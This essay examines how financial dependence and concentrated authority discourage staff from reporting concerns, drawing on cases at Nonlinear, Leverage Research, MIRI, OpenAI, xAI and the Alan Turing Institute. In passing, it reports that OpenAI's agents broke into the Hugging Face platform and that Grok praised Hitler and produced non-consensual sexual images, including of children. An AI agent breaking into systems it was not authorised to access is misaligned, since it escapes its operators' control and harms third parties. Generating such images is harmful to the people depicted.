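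The boss may also supply essentials such as housing, food or travel. Suppose one employee receives $4,000 a month in cash, and another receives $1,500 in cash and $2,500 worth of board and lodging. Both packages cost the employer the same, but the second employee can save only from the $1,500, and if she falls out with her boss she may need a new home as well as a new job. Such arrangements are not inherently exploitative, since field stations and ships have to house their staff, but they carry more risk when the person who provides the room also decides who stays. Pay at Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, became the subject of a public dispute.

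It is harder to judge how unpaid posts affect people's willingness to object. A volunteer with family money and no plans to stay in the field has little to lose by objecting. One who works for free in the hope of a job has already given up a lot to earn the leader's good opinion, and could lose it by asking one awkward question.

### Why high pay can also silence people

Well-paid staff have more to lose, so raising salaries could make them quieter. EY's *Global Integrity Report* gives this objection some support. In its survey, 43% of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. But these percentages include people who had no concerns to report, and board members may learn of more misconduct than employees do. Gallup counted only US staff who knew of unethical behaviour, and found that 55% of leaders and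 managers had reported it, compared with 43% of staff overall.

Seniority is not the same as pay, and neither survey isolates the effect of salary. Financial analysts are a more useful comparison. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the analysts who exposed a fraud held "All Star" status, a ranking that brings the highest salaries in the profession, compared with 9.8% of other analysts covering the same companies. The sample was small, and analysts may need a strong reputation before anyone believes them. Still, very high pay did not keep these analysts quiet. They did not work for the companies they exposed, and they were less likely than their peers to be demoted afterwards.

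Dependence explains these cases better than pay does. If an engineer earns $25,000 a month, has $300,000 in savings and could find a similar job in two months, losing her job would cost her $50,000, a sixth of her savings. If a research fellow earns $2,500 a month, has $3,000 in savings and needs six months to find work, losing her job would cost her only $15,000, but that is five times her savings, and she might be unable to pay her rent.

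Suppose the engineer's employer can also cancel $2 million of shares that she has already earned. Her potential loss rises to $2.05 million, nearly seven times her savings. She could still pay the rent, so she is less desperate than the fellow, but she has a powerful reason to stay silent. OpenAI's former equity terms raised this concern. Letting her keep the shares would remove most of her potential loss, but a pay rise would do little for a fellow whose visa and next reference still depend on her boss.

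## Reported cases in small AI organisations

Published accounts from small AI organisations describe people who were afraid to complain about those they worked and lived with. They contain much less about anyone suppressing concerns over the research itself. The clearest exception is by a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who described pressure over her opinions about AI. Many of the same people appear in several of the cases, as colleagues, housemates, witnesses or investigators.

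### What a case report can show

A survey may find that people with little money complain less. A detailed account of one job can show how this happens by describing who held the bank account, who chose the house, and what the boss said when an employee asked for a raise.

Reported cases cannot show how often such abuse happens. Nobody publishes an exposé of an ordinary workplace, and the people most afraid to speak never appear in one. Ben Pace, who investigated the organisation Nonlinear in 2023, warned readers that he had mostly searched for negative information. He suggested that they first imagine the worst credible stories anyone could find about a typical organisation, then ask whether his were worse. The comparison is sensible but difficult, because few organisations have had someone spend a hundred hours or more looking for complaints about them.

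Good reports from other staff are weak evidence too that a leader treats everyone well. In a discussion of abuse in these communities, one outsider pointed out that a few people may suffer a great deal while most see nothing wrong. Suppose a leader mistreats two of 21 staff, and a funder telephones three of the 21 at random. The funder has a 73% chance of reaching neither of the two, and close to a 100% chance if the leader chooses the three referees.

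A case report also cannot establish what happened when the witnesses disagree. The only possible witnesses to most of the disputed events at Nonlinear were the two complainants and the three people they complained about.

### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety research. A couple founded Nonlinear in 2021, and one founder's brother also worked there. It ran a podcast of forum posts, awarded prizes and grants, and helped people start new organisations. Ozy Brennan, a blogger who reviewed the dispute in detail, notes that one founder was also the main funder.

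Two employees, whom Pace called Alice and Chloe, lived and travelled with the founders for several months between late 2021 and mid-2022. Chloe ran operations and worked as the founders' personal assistant, which included cleaning and shopping. Nonlinear gave each of them $1,000 a month plus room, food and travel, a package it valued at about $70,000 a year, of which 17% was cash. Brennan found that a third of what Nonlinear spent on Chloe went on rent, and a quarter on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone, which she needed for the job. One commenter on the review pointed out that renting a separate place would have used up nearly all the cash.

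Pace works for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. In September 2023 he published his conclusion that Alice and Chloe had depended on their bosses for money, companionship and legal status, had taken physical and legal risks they regretted, and had good reason to fear retaliation. Alice said she had €700 in her account when she quit. Chloe had driven on errands without a licence. Pace also reported that a founder had asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border.

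According to Pace, one founder told him she expected an understanding with employees that neither side would speak badly of the other. Several people told him that the other founder's stories about his tactics in business disputes had frightened them. After Alice left, a founder sent her a warning. In Nonlinear's own paraphrase, the founder asked Alice to stop attacking her and said she would otherwise have to defend herself by revealing what Alice had done, which would end Alice's career.

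In December 2023, Nonlinear replied that the accusations were almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated. It said that Chloe had a written contract and knew about the household work before she accepted the job. According to Nonlinear, Alice spent two of her four months living and working elsewhere, told the founders that she had a business earning about $3,000 a month, and later chose her own pay of $72,000 a year. Nonlinear also said that it paid for Chloe's boyfriend to live with the group for two of her five months, that she had wanted to learn to drive and could have taken taxis, and that the drugs were legal medicine from a pharmacy. It said the business stories were meant to help staff protect themselves.

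Nonlinear also defended the warning to Alice. It argued that people may answer damaging falsehoods about themselves, and that giving notice first is kinder than not. It said that people will hear only one side if they call it brave when a junior person tells their story but retaliation when a senior person does. It added that Alice and Chloe had criticised the founders for a year and a half, and that the lawsuits and stalkers they feared had never appeared.

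The founders needed a way to answer claims they believed were false, but a warning that their answer would end someone's career would also frighten an employee whose complaints were true. Their reply then disclosed private information about one complainant, which Brennan called "completely beyond the pale". Future employees can read it and see what might happen to them if they complain.

#### The dispute over publication

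Pace had a three-hour call with the founders a few days before he published. They asked for a week to gather their evidence, he refused, and they threatened to sue Lightcone. Pace's sources feared reprisals, and a delay would have given the founders more time to pressure them. Nonlinear said it made the threat because Pace would not look at its evidence. It decided not to sue, on the grounds that a lawsuit would increase "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

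The refusal meant that the post went out with a claim uncorrected, although someone who had seen a draft had sent a screenshot contradicting it two hours before publication. Pace had gathered a great deal of testimony, but had barely heard from three of the five people present. After publishing, he paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each, which he disclosed. He described the money as compensation for their time and courage, but Nonlinear argued that it made him harder to persuade.

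One commenter on Brennan's review was glad that Lightcone had investigated, but thought the rushed fact-checking was unfair and possibly harmful enough to outweigh the benefits. He proposed that investigators in future cases commit in advance to publishing, so that the accused would gain nothing by pressing sources to withdraw. Another commenter replied that US defamation law might undermine this plan. Publishing after a source had retracted would increase the investigator's legal risk, so the accused would still have a reason to press sources.

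#### What the two sides agree on

Brennan found that the two sides agreed on the general outline of what happened and mainly disagreed about whether it was bad. Pace had made at least three factual errors. For example, he wrote that Chloe had risked jail for driving without a licence, when she had risked a $50 fine, and he wrongly said that Alice was the only person in Nonlinear's programme for new organisations. In its reply, Nonlinear repeatedly put quotation marks around its own paraphrases, often making its critics sound more extreme than they were.

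Nonlinear said it always paid on time, but its own screenshots show that Alice's April stipend arrived in mid-June and her May stipend in July. At least part of the delay may not have been its fault. Both sides agree that a founder asked Alice to bring prescription stimulants back from Mexico. Brennan, who is not a lawyer, thinks that carrying them without a prescription would have been a felony, though the founder probably did not realise this. As for the driving, Brennan accepts that the founders may not have meant to pressure Chloe, but doubts that she had a realistic alternative, because her job required regular trips in places with poor transport.

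Chloe may also have depended on Nonlinear for a visa. Pace told Brennan that the organisation planned to employ Chloe formally once she had a US work visa, and expected her to prepare both her own and the employer's side of the application. Brennan did not have time to check this with Nonlinear. Nonlinear gives a different explanation, that it had not yet incorporated and that setting up the legal entity was one of Chloe's tasks.

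Nonlinear emphasises that only two of its 21 employees complained. That would not be surprising if each employee had an independent 10% chance of a bad experience, since at least two of the 21 would then have one 64% of the time. But Brennan could confirm only 12 to 14 employees, many of them unpaid, and by Pace's count only two worked in person with the founders. Those two were the ones who complained, which would happen 1% of the time at the same 10% rate. They shared a house and bosses, so their experiences were hardly independent, but the comparison suggests that the living arrangement mattered more than anything common to all of Nonlinear's jobs.

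Brennan did not consider the founders evil or abusive and opposed expelling them from the movement, but advised funders against supporting their mentoring work. After Nonlinear replied, Pace said he was re-examining the two or three claims it contradicted most directly (*All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments). Nonlinear says that all its staff now work remotely and that it has ended shared living with employees and dropped the old pay structure. These changes remove much of the dependence, whichever account is right.

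Alice and Chloe complained about their pay, their safety and how Nonlinear's founders treated them. Neither described being afraid to criticise the founders' research, and nobody in this case alleges that Nonlinear suppressed a concern about AI research.

### Leverage Research

Leverage Research mainly studied psychology from 2011 to 2019, hoping to make its own members capable enough to improve the world on a large scale. Although it was not an AI organisation, it belongs with these cases because its members moved in the same Bay Area circles as several AI safety groups and its critics described a similar mixture of work, housing and friendship. Members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and then in Oakland.

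*Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), a forum post, compared the organisation with a checklist for "high-demand groups", a narrower term than "cult". It accepted that a group can have good reasons for some of these features, but argued that people dealing with Leverage should know about them. In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of her experience, which prompted others to come forward.

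One participant in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a discussion of Curzi's account, had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014. The visitor recalled people working about 80 hours a week, treating the founder as a legendary theorist and believing that his theory had "solved psychology". The visitor confirmed some insularity and imbalance of power, but had never come across a non-disclosure agreement or the talk of "demons" that features in accounts of Leverage. Such a short stay also gave little idea of the psychological effects.

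The visitor had stayed anonymous for years to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. Soon after first commenting openly, the visitor received an email saying that Leverage's founder had already guessed who wrote an anonymous post about the organisation in 2018. The guess was correct. Nobody had made a threat, but the episode shows how hard it is to stay anonymous in a small circle.

Leverage had a team that reviewed requests to share information. In response to the accounts, the organisation said the team had granted most requests, and that its executive director could not recall the team ever refusing permission to publish ordinary personal information online. It admitted that the policy had made normal contact with outsiders harder than intended, and expressed concern about harm from psychological practices. A low refusal rate is only partly reassuring, because people may not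 ask for permission they expect the team to refuse.

Leverage's former head of operations defended the research more strongly. In extracts in *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (2022), she wrote that the work could look like "unproductive delusion" from outside but was deliberate exploration, and had produced what many members considered groundbreaking theories of the mind. She also acknowledged how badly the group's break-up had affected people who relied on it. Another commenter argued that the communities around MIRI also had group houses, admired leaders and unusual psychological techniques, and overlooked the strangeness of these practices only because they were their own.

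Someone else who had spent time at Leverage reported a much better experience, and suggested this was because they had been building a separate company and had mostly had friends outside the group. One person's explanation proves little, but it fits the idea that people are safer when their work, home and friendships do not all depend on the same leader.

The facts remain contested. On 1 July 2026 the journalist Lydia Laurenson published a long article on Leverage after two and a half years of work. In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, she explains that former members gave her access because they considered her friendly as well as independent, and that several of them are her friends. A reporter with fewer friends in the group might have written a harsher article, but might not have got the interviews. Laurenson withdrew the article from *New York Magazine* because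 she felt any version published there would be subtly hostile to the group. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, who once interned at Leverage, thought almost everything in the article was literally true, but that it emphasised the wrong things, left out serious deception that he attributes to Leverage staff, and treated Curzi's account dismissively. His comments are quoted in *Lydia Laurenson: The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, a forum post about the article.

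Most employees left Leverage Research in 2019, when it restructured. According to *About Leverage Research*, the organisation now studies the history of science, gives outside researchers access to introspection methods from its earlier research, and supports people trying to build new scientific fields.

Abuse and research safety are more closely linked at Leverage than at Nonlinear, because Leverage tried its psychological methods on its own members. A member who felt harmed by a technique had evidence about the safety of the research as well as a personal grievance, and secrecy could have hidden both. But these sources contain no specific example of a leader suppressing a warning about the methods.

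### MIRI and CFAR

MIRI does theoretical research on how to make advanced AI safe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning, and the two organisations have had close social and professional ties. Shortly after Curzi's account appeared, a former MIRI researcher published her own, comparing MIRI's environment with the one Curzi had described. She described rules that discouraged researchers from asking one another what they were working on. She also wrote that colleagues had tried hard to convince her that powerful AI would arrive soon, and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about the subject.

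MIRI had a serious reason for secrecy, since publishing certain results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. But secrecy leaves fewer people who can notice a mistake, and a flaw is much more likely to go unquestioned when only one or two colleagues understand a project.

Belief in the mission can also make it hard to voice doubts, even when no one threatens punishment. People often report problems out of conscience, but someone who believes that public criticism could hasten a catastrophe, or weaken the one group able to prevent it, may feel morally obliged to stay silent. The same belief could also lead people to speak up, since errors in vital work are especially important to correct. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether staff can take an objection to someone inside the organisation who will treat it as a contribution to the mission.

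Many MIRI and CFAR staff joined the discussion of the account. One person who had worked for both described their own bad experiences as ordinary workplace problems, though they accepted that several people had legitimate grievances. This person was confident that the psychological harm at Leverage had been more widespread and of a different kind. They also thought the MIRI and CFAR staff were trying to work out what had happened, while Leverage employees in similar discussions had mostly tried to protect Leverage's reputation.

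CFAR also faced questions about how it had handled sexual misconduct by people in its community. A commenter on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* said CFAR's leaders had known about serious harm in two cases and tolerated it. A CFAR leader replied that she had made "stupid and harmful errors" and should have recognised the problem sooner in one case and asked more questions in the other. She said she had never intended to tolerate serious harm, and she remembered a key meeting differently from the person who described it. Another participant cited CFAR's public statement on one of the cases, in which it admitted serious failings but said it had acted quickly once it knew of the abuse.

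Of these cases, the former MIRI researcher's account comes closest to suppressed technical dissent, because she described pressure over what she thought and said about AI. But it is one person's recollection of disagreements, and her colleagues may have been arguing in good faith. Trying hard to persuade colleagues is normal in research, but it becomes a way of silencing them when they expect to lose their jobs or friends if they remain unconvinced.

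### Sexual harassment around Bay Area AI communities

In early 2023 *Time* and Bloomberg published reports in which women described sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism and in neighbouring communities concerned with AI. Some readers questioned whether the coverage was fair, asking how closely the accused men were connected to particular organisations and whether harassment was more common in these communities than elsewhere. It is not known whether harassment is more common, because nobody has measured it in these groups with a proper sample. The men's connections to organisations are hard to establish because many of the relevant events take place at parties and in shared houses, where a guest may also be a possible employer or investor.

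Later that year a woman working in AI published a pseudonymous account. She described men who had studied "red pill" seduction scripts, which teach men to keep going when a woman does not consent. When she and another woman tried to deal with misconduct connected to a "hacker house", a shared home for people in technology, they faced retaliation from the house.

In the discussion that followed, she described a hypothetical case of a wealthy founder in his late thirties touching a frightened 17-year-old at a party, and suggested that a bystander should talk to him politely. A commenter replied that the host should throw him out. She agreed. After years of expecting to be ignored, she had lowered her sense of what was reasonable to ask for, and she explained that she had suggested a milder response because she was used to people getting angry or calling her too conservative.

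She also wrote that many victims wanted to speak publicly but feared defamation suits. A lawyer in the discussion suggested promising selected victims in advance that a fund would pay for their defence. A threatening letter costs little to send and can frighten someone who cannot afford a lawyer, but few rich men would want to go through with a public lawsuit against someone whose defence is funded.

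These accounts do not identify a safety concern that harassment suppressed. The woman who wrote the pseudonymous account said that she intended to stay in AI despite the harassment.

The Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism is the main body that handles complaints in effective altruism. Pace wrote that four of his interviewees would talk only if he kept their information from this team, and that some expected sharing it to hurt their chances of funding. He compared the team to an institutionalised whisper network, which collects sensitive information but can seldom act on it openly. In a reply to *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation*, a manager on the team agreed that its role was not always clear and apologised for the difficulties this caused. She said that only some of the ambiguity was unavoidable.

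Confidentiality can also be unfair to the accused. Alice and Chloe took their complaints to the Centre and asked it not to tell Nonlinear. The Centre reportedly stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences, while the founders had no chance to answer the specific complaints. Confidentiality protected Alice and Chloe, who were frightened, but neither side got a proper hearing for more than a year as a result.

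### Housing, friends and funders in place of a personnel department

| Case | Alleged mistreatment | Source of dependence | Who could handle a complaint | Suppressed research concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Intimidation, unsafe requests (denied) | Low cash pay, shared housing, possibly a visa | The founders | None alleged |
| Leverage Research | Psychological harm, secrecy | Shared housing, friends, belief in the founder's theory | The leadership | No specific example |
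| MIRI and CFAR | Pressure over opinions, poor handling of misconduct | Friends, belief in the mission | The leadership, sometimes with outside help | Pressure over views about AI, in one account |
| Bay Area AI communities | Sexual harassment, retaliation | Introductions, housing, reputation | Hosts, event organisers, the Community Health team | None identified |

Low pay is central only at Nonlinear, where it mattered mainly because the founders also provided employees' housing, travel and most of their social contact. Concentrated authority is more consistent across the cases. In the three that involve an organisation, a complaint about a leader would normally have gone to that leader or to one of the leader's close colleagues.

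A personnel department can keep records, tell the accused what the complaint is, and handle the case without having to socialise with either side. In small AI groups, this work falls to people who already have other roles. Pace first heard about Nonlinear because he decided who could visit Lightcone's office. He then investigated the complaints and published his findings on forums including the one his employer runs. A CFAR leader ended up judging misconduct cases, and said that nobody she knew of was doing the work needed to "safeguard a community of many hundreds". A personnel department would not have solved all of these problems, because it works for the employer. Staff have also made serious complaints at institutions large enough to have one, such as the Alan Turing Institute and OpenAI.

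Funders are in a better position to ask questions, but they often don't share the answers. In the discussion of Curzi's account, a former guest manager at a grant-making fund said that some organisations had poor reputations among well-connected people that newcomers never heard about. The fund had too few staff to explain its doubts to every applicant, and publishing them would have discouraged applications. A new graduate can therefore accept a job that a better-connected person would have warned her against.

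Friends can help most when they do not depend on the same leader. While Chloe was at Nonlinear, she described her working conditions to a friend outside the household. The friend urged her to leave at once and offered to pay for her flight out of the country. Chloe then set a date for booking a flight and kept to it.

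## Cases from research institutes and large AI companies

Staff at large AI organisations have also accused their leaders of ignoring or punishing people who raised concerns, even though these organisations have boards and written policies and mostly pay well. The main cases come from the Alan Turing Institute, OpenAI and xAI. The organisations deny the accusations or have not answered them in detail, and no court is known to have ruled on any of them. Large companies do not silence everyone, however. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public call to slow down development.

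Most of these cases are about retaliation for dissent, and few involve harassment. Retaliation and harassment can each happen without the other, so the cases are better evidence about concentrated authority than about abusive behaviour. A ruling against the University of Cambridge is the exception, since it arose from complaints of bullying.

| Case | Main allegation | Harassment or bullying alleged | Reply | Outside decision |
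|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Leaders ignored staff and misused public money | A "toxic" culture | An investigation found no substance | Formal advice from the charity regulator |
| Cambridge, Institute of Astronomy | The university mishandled complaints | Bullying | The university announced a review | The university lost at a tribunal |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Leavers had to promise silence or risk their shares | No | OpenAI withdrew the terms | None known |
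| OpenAI, 2026 | Dismissal for safety work with outsiders | No | The staff broke information rules | None known |
| xAI | Dismissal for safety warnings | No | A representative said she was unaware of the dismissal | None known |

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with more than 400 employees and is funded mostly by the government. In 2024 dozens of staff sent its board a letter of no confidence, warning that cost cuts were putting the institute's reputation at risk. Staff say the board ignored the letter.

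Someone also complained anonymously to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees the institute's funding. UKRI passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). UKRI said it had not investigated directly because the institute is an independent legal entity. The institute said that an independent investigation had found no concerns. Even if the investigation was fair, someone who complains to a funder because they distrust their own leaders will not be reassured when the funder sends the complaint back to the institute.

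In August 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a "toxic internal culture" and failing to deliver the charity's mission. They also said the institute was close to collapse because the technology secretary had threatened to withdraw £100 million of funding. The Commission opened a compliance case, and the chief executive announced her resignation soon afterwards. She said her work on the institute's transformation was ending and it was the right time for new leadership. The government had just told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security, so her resignation doesn't show that the staff were right.

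The chair denied the accusations in an interview for BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*. He said an independent third party had investigated every concern and found "no substance", but he did not name the investigator. Without knowing who investigated, who chose them and which staff they spoke to, an outsider cannot tell whether the accusations were false or whether witnesses were too frightened to support them. The original whistleblowers still worked at the institute and spoke to the BBC anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. People with that fear might also be guarded with an investigator they thought their leaders had chosen.

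The whistleblowers' account also calls for caution. The institute had told about 50 employees that they were at risk of redundancy, and people who may lose their jobs in a reorganisation are likely to judge its leaders harshly. Some of the complaints may have been about strategy rather than misconduct, such as the shift towards defence work, which staff can reasonably oppose. However, redundancies can hide retaliation, because a manager can put a critic on the list without giving a personal reason.

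The Commission gave the institute formal advice and closed its case in March 2026. The outcome gives each side some support. The Commission did not escalate the case to a statutory inquiry, its most serious kind of investigation, which fits the chair's view that the accusations lacked substance. But a regulator has little reason to give trustees formal advice if it thinks everything is in order, so the advice lends some weight to the whistleblowers' view that the institute had real problems.

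The 2024 letter was dissent but not a safety report, and none of these accusations is that the institute hid a dangerous result. The case is useful mainly for showing how long a dispute can last in an organisation with a board, a whistleblowing team, a funder and a regulator. Staff went to all four, and the Commission's decision came more than a year after the letter.

### A tribunal ruling against Cambridge

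The University of Cambridge lost a tribunal case in 2026 over bullying complaints at its Institute of Astronomy. Its vice-chancellor then said the university needed to closely examine how it had handled the allegations, and announced an independent review (Times Higher Education's *Cambridge to hold another review after losing tribunal* (2026)). It was the second independent inquiry the university had announced within a week.

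This case did not involve AI, but it is the only one here in which an outside body heard both sides and ruled against the employer, a university. It shows that a large employer with formal procedures can mishandle complaints badly enough to lose at a tribunal, and that a complainant may need a ruling to get the employer to re-examine its conduct. The ruling does not establish that every allegation of bullying was true, because a tribunal decides legal claims.

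Few people in a small AI group could follow the same route. A tribunal case takes time and money, and someone on a three-month fellowship would probably have left long before a hearing. A ruling may also come too late to help, because it cannot restore their working relationship with the only senior person in their specialty.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's former exit agreements could make it extremely expensive for people who had left to criticize the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them from criticizing the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights they had already earned. Employees who signed also could not reveal that the agreement existed. One departing researcher put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

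An employee could admire her manager, leave on good terms and still be unable to tell the public about a danger. The secrecy clause was particularly harmful because it hid the reason for her silence, so observers might have concluded that former staff had no criticisms.

OpenAI's chief executive said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Even if OpenAI never enforced the threat, it could still have discouraged former employees from speaking, since a 5% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $100,000.

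In June 2024, a few weeks after the terms became public, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees. The four current employees and two of the former ones signed anonymously.

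The anonymous signatures suggest that people were still afraid after the exit terms were removed, although the letter came out so soon afterwards that they may not yet have trusted the change. Current employees also have more to lose than former ones, because an employer can take away their salary and unvested shares by dismissing them, without needing an unusual contract.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

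Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies. They argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

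Each of the three describes a different reason for being fired:

- Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, while it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. He says the company told him it no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job.
- Mikita Balesni worked on an agreement between companies to keep AI models monitorable, which means that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot problems in it. He says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing intellectual property, and says he removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed.
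- Jasmine Wang says the company fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.

Korbak wrote that he received no details of what he had said wrongly, and that "nothing was put in writing". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes this and OpenAI's response that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a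 pattern of misconduct, but the company did not disclose the specific violations.

The two sides agree on more than their public argument suggests. Wang accepts that she opened an email she was not meant to read, and the other two accept that they talked a lot with outsiders. The two sides disagree mainly about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but the three write that the company was developing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation in real time. If the three are right, an honest employee could break a rule without knowing it, and a manager could choose which breaches to punish.

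Several facts count against the claim of retaliation. The researchers themselves say that staff at OpenAI could disagree openly until the dismissals, and that the company encouraged them to work with outside experts. People whose jobs involve sharing information with outsiders also have more chances than most employees to break rules about sharing it, so some of them would probably be dismissed for such breaches even at a company that welcomed their views.

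OpenAI's account is hard to check because the company has not disclosed the details. Privacy does not explain why it would withhold them from the people it dismissed, although employers often keep personnel matters private, sometimes for good legal reasons. The three also deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. They say they were rumoured inside the company to have shared a board-level memo, an accusation nobody had raised with them. A written list of violations would help to settle the matter, as would evidence of how OpenAI treated other staff who had shared similar material but had not been outspoken about safety.

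The dismissals could discourage other employees from raising concerns even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Suppose an employee used to think that discussing a worry with an outside evaluator carried a 5% risk of dismissal. She now gives the researchers' account even odds of being true, and puts the risk at 20% if it is true and 5% if it isn't. Her overall estimate rises to 12.5%. In the simple model, with p × V still at 4, she would once have spoken up if she stood to lose less than 80, but now she does so only if she stands to lose less than 32. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how uncertainty about which conduct led to the dismissals can make colleagues more cautious, even if they aren't convinced by the researchers' account.

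The three describe such an effect among their former colleagues. They are not neutral witnesses, and no survey has tested whether OpenAI staff now speak up less. OpenAI could publish clear rules for working with outside safety organisations, as the three asked, which would reduce the uncertainty without revealing anything about individuals.

They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. This has not happened, and OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that METR would be one of four outside assessors working inside the company. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI had not rejected outside scrutiny altogether, but it does not show why OpenAI fired the three, since a company accused of punishing safety work has an obvious reason to be seen supporting it.

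### The lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026 an engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and its owner, SpaceX. He claims in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, that xAI fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns. No court has yet tested this claim.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and says he lived in the office for his first four months. The company promoted him in December 2024, and he began reporting to one of its co-founders. He says he warned the co-founder and others that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and later proposed stronger tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. According to Kim, the co-founder responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless" and had earlier said that AI would kill everyone anyway.

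In the summer of 2025, Kim studied political and racial bias in Grok. In July, while he was doing this work, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Kim moved to the safety team full-time and sent a written report on discrimination to the company's lawyers in August. He says he gave Elon Musk, who founded xAI, an update on Friday 12 September and planned to present his work to the leadership the following week. On Monday 15 September, the co-founder told him the project was "not working out" and fired him.

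Kim telephoned xAI's outside safety adviser during the meeting, and the adviser objected that the dismissal had no basis. Kim says the co-founder made him end the call. An HR representative then took his laptop and escorted him out. The adviser later told Kim that he had argued with the co-founder again, and that the reasons for the dismissal kept changing. That night Kim asked Musk to reinstate him but got no reply. If this account is right, neither HR nor direct access to Musk protected Kim from his supervisor.

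The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Kim dates complaints or reports to at least five of the ten months from December 2024 to September 2025, so a dismissal in a randomly chosen month of that period would have had at least an even chance of falling in the same month as one of them. The planned presentation is stronger evidence because it was within a few days of the dismissal, though an employee who often briefs leaders will often have a briefing coming up.

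The changing explanations would be stronger evidence if a court confirmed them. Kim can testify to part of this himself, since he says the co-founder made accusations in the meeting and then took them back. The rest of his account comes from the adviser, who could also testify but has close ties to Kim. The adviser worked with him on the bias project and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president shortly before he sued.

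Kim's lawyers point out that the chatbot Grok later produced sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. This supports his general claim that xAI needed better safeguards, although his own warnings were mostly about weapons and discrimination. It does not establish why he lost his job, since he could have lost it for another reason even if he was right about every risk.

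xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the lawsuit, in a report carried by Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). No public reply from the co-founder is known. On 16 October, after a subpoena, a senior manager responsible for xAI's relations with governments testified to the New York City Council. She said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and of his allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

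Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that the council's speaker told reporters she believed the manager was lying, but nobody has shown that the manager was. Someone who deals with governments may have known little about an engineer's dismissal a year earlier, although the lawsuit had been public for four months by then. Nobody at the hearing explained why xAI fired Kim, and no answer to the lawsuit or ruling on it is known.

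Kim also told the council that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees worked on safety training while he was there. If so, a large company can depend on as few people to notice certain dangers as a small group does. Suppose each of the three independently has a 40% chance of reporting a problem. The chance that at least one reports it is 78%, but it falls to 64% if one of them leaves and to 40% if two do. Kim says most of the safety team left after his dismissal.

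He also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop him from receiving shares he had not yet earned. OpenAI's old exit terms instead threatened shares that people had already earned, but the effect on an employee could be similar. Someone a month away from receiving a large block of shares has a strong reason to wait before raising an awkward concern, and another block may be due soon after that.

### A thousand signatures

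The open letter of July 2026 is the best evidence that staff at large AI companies are not generally silent. After the break-in at Hugging Face, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and his colleagues report that 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. Two years earlier, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously.

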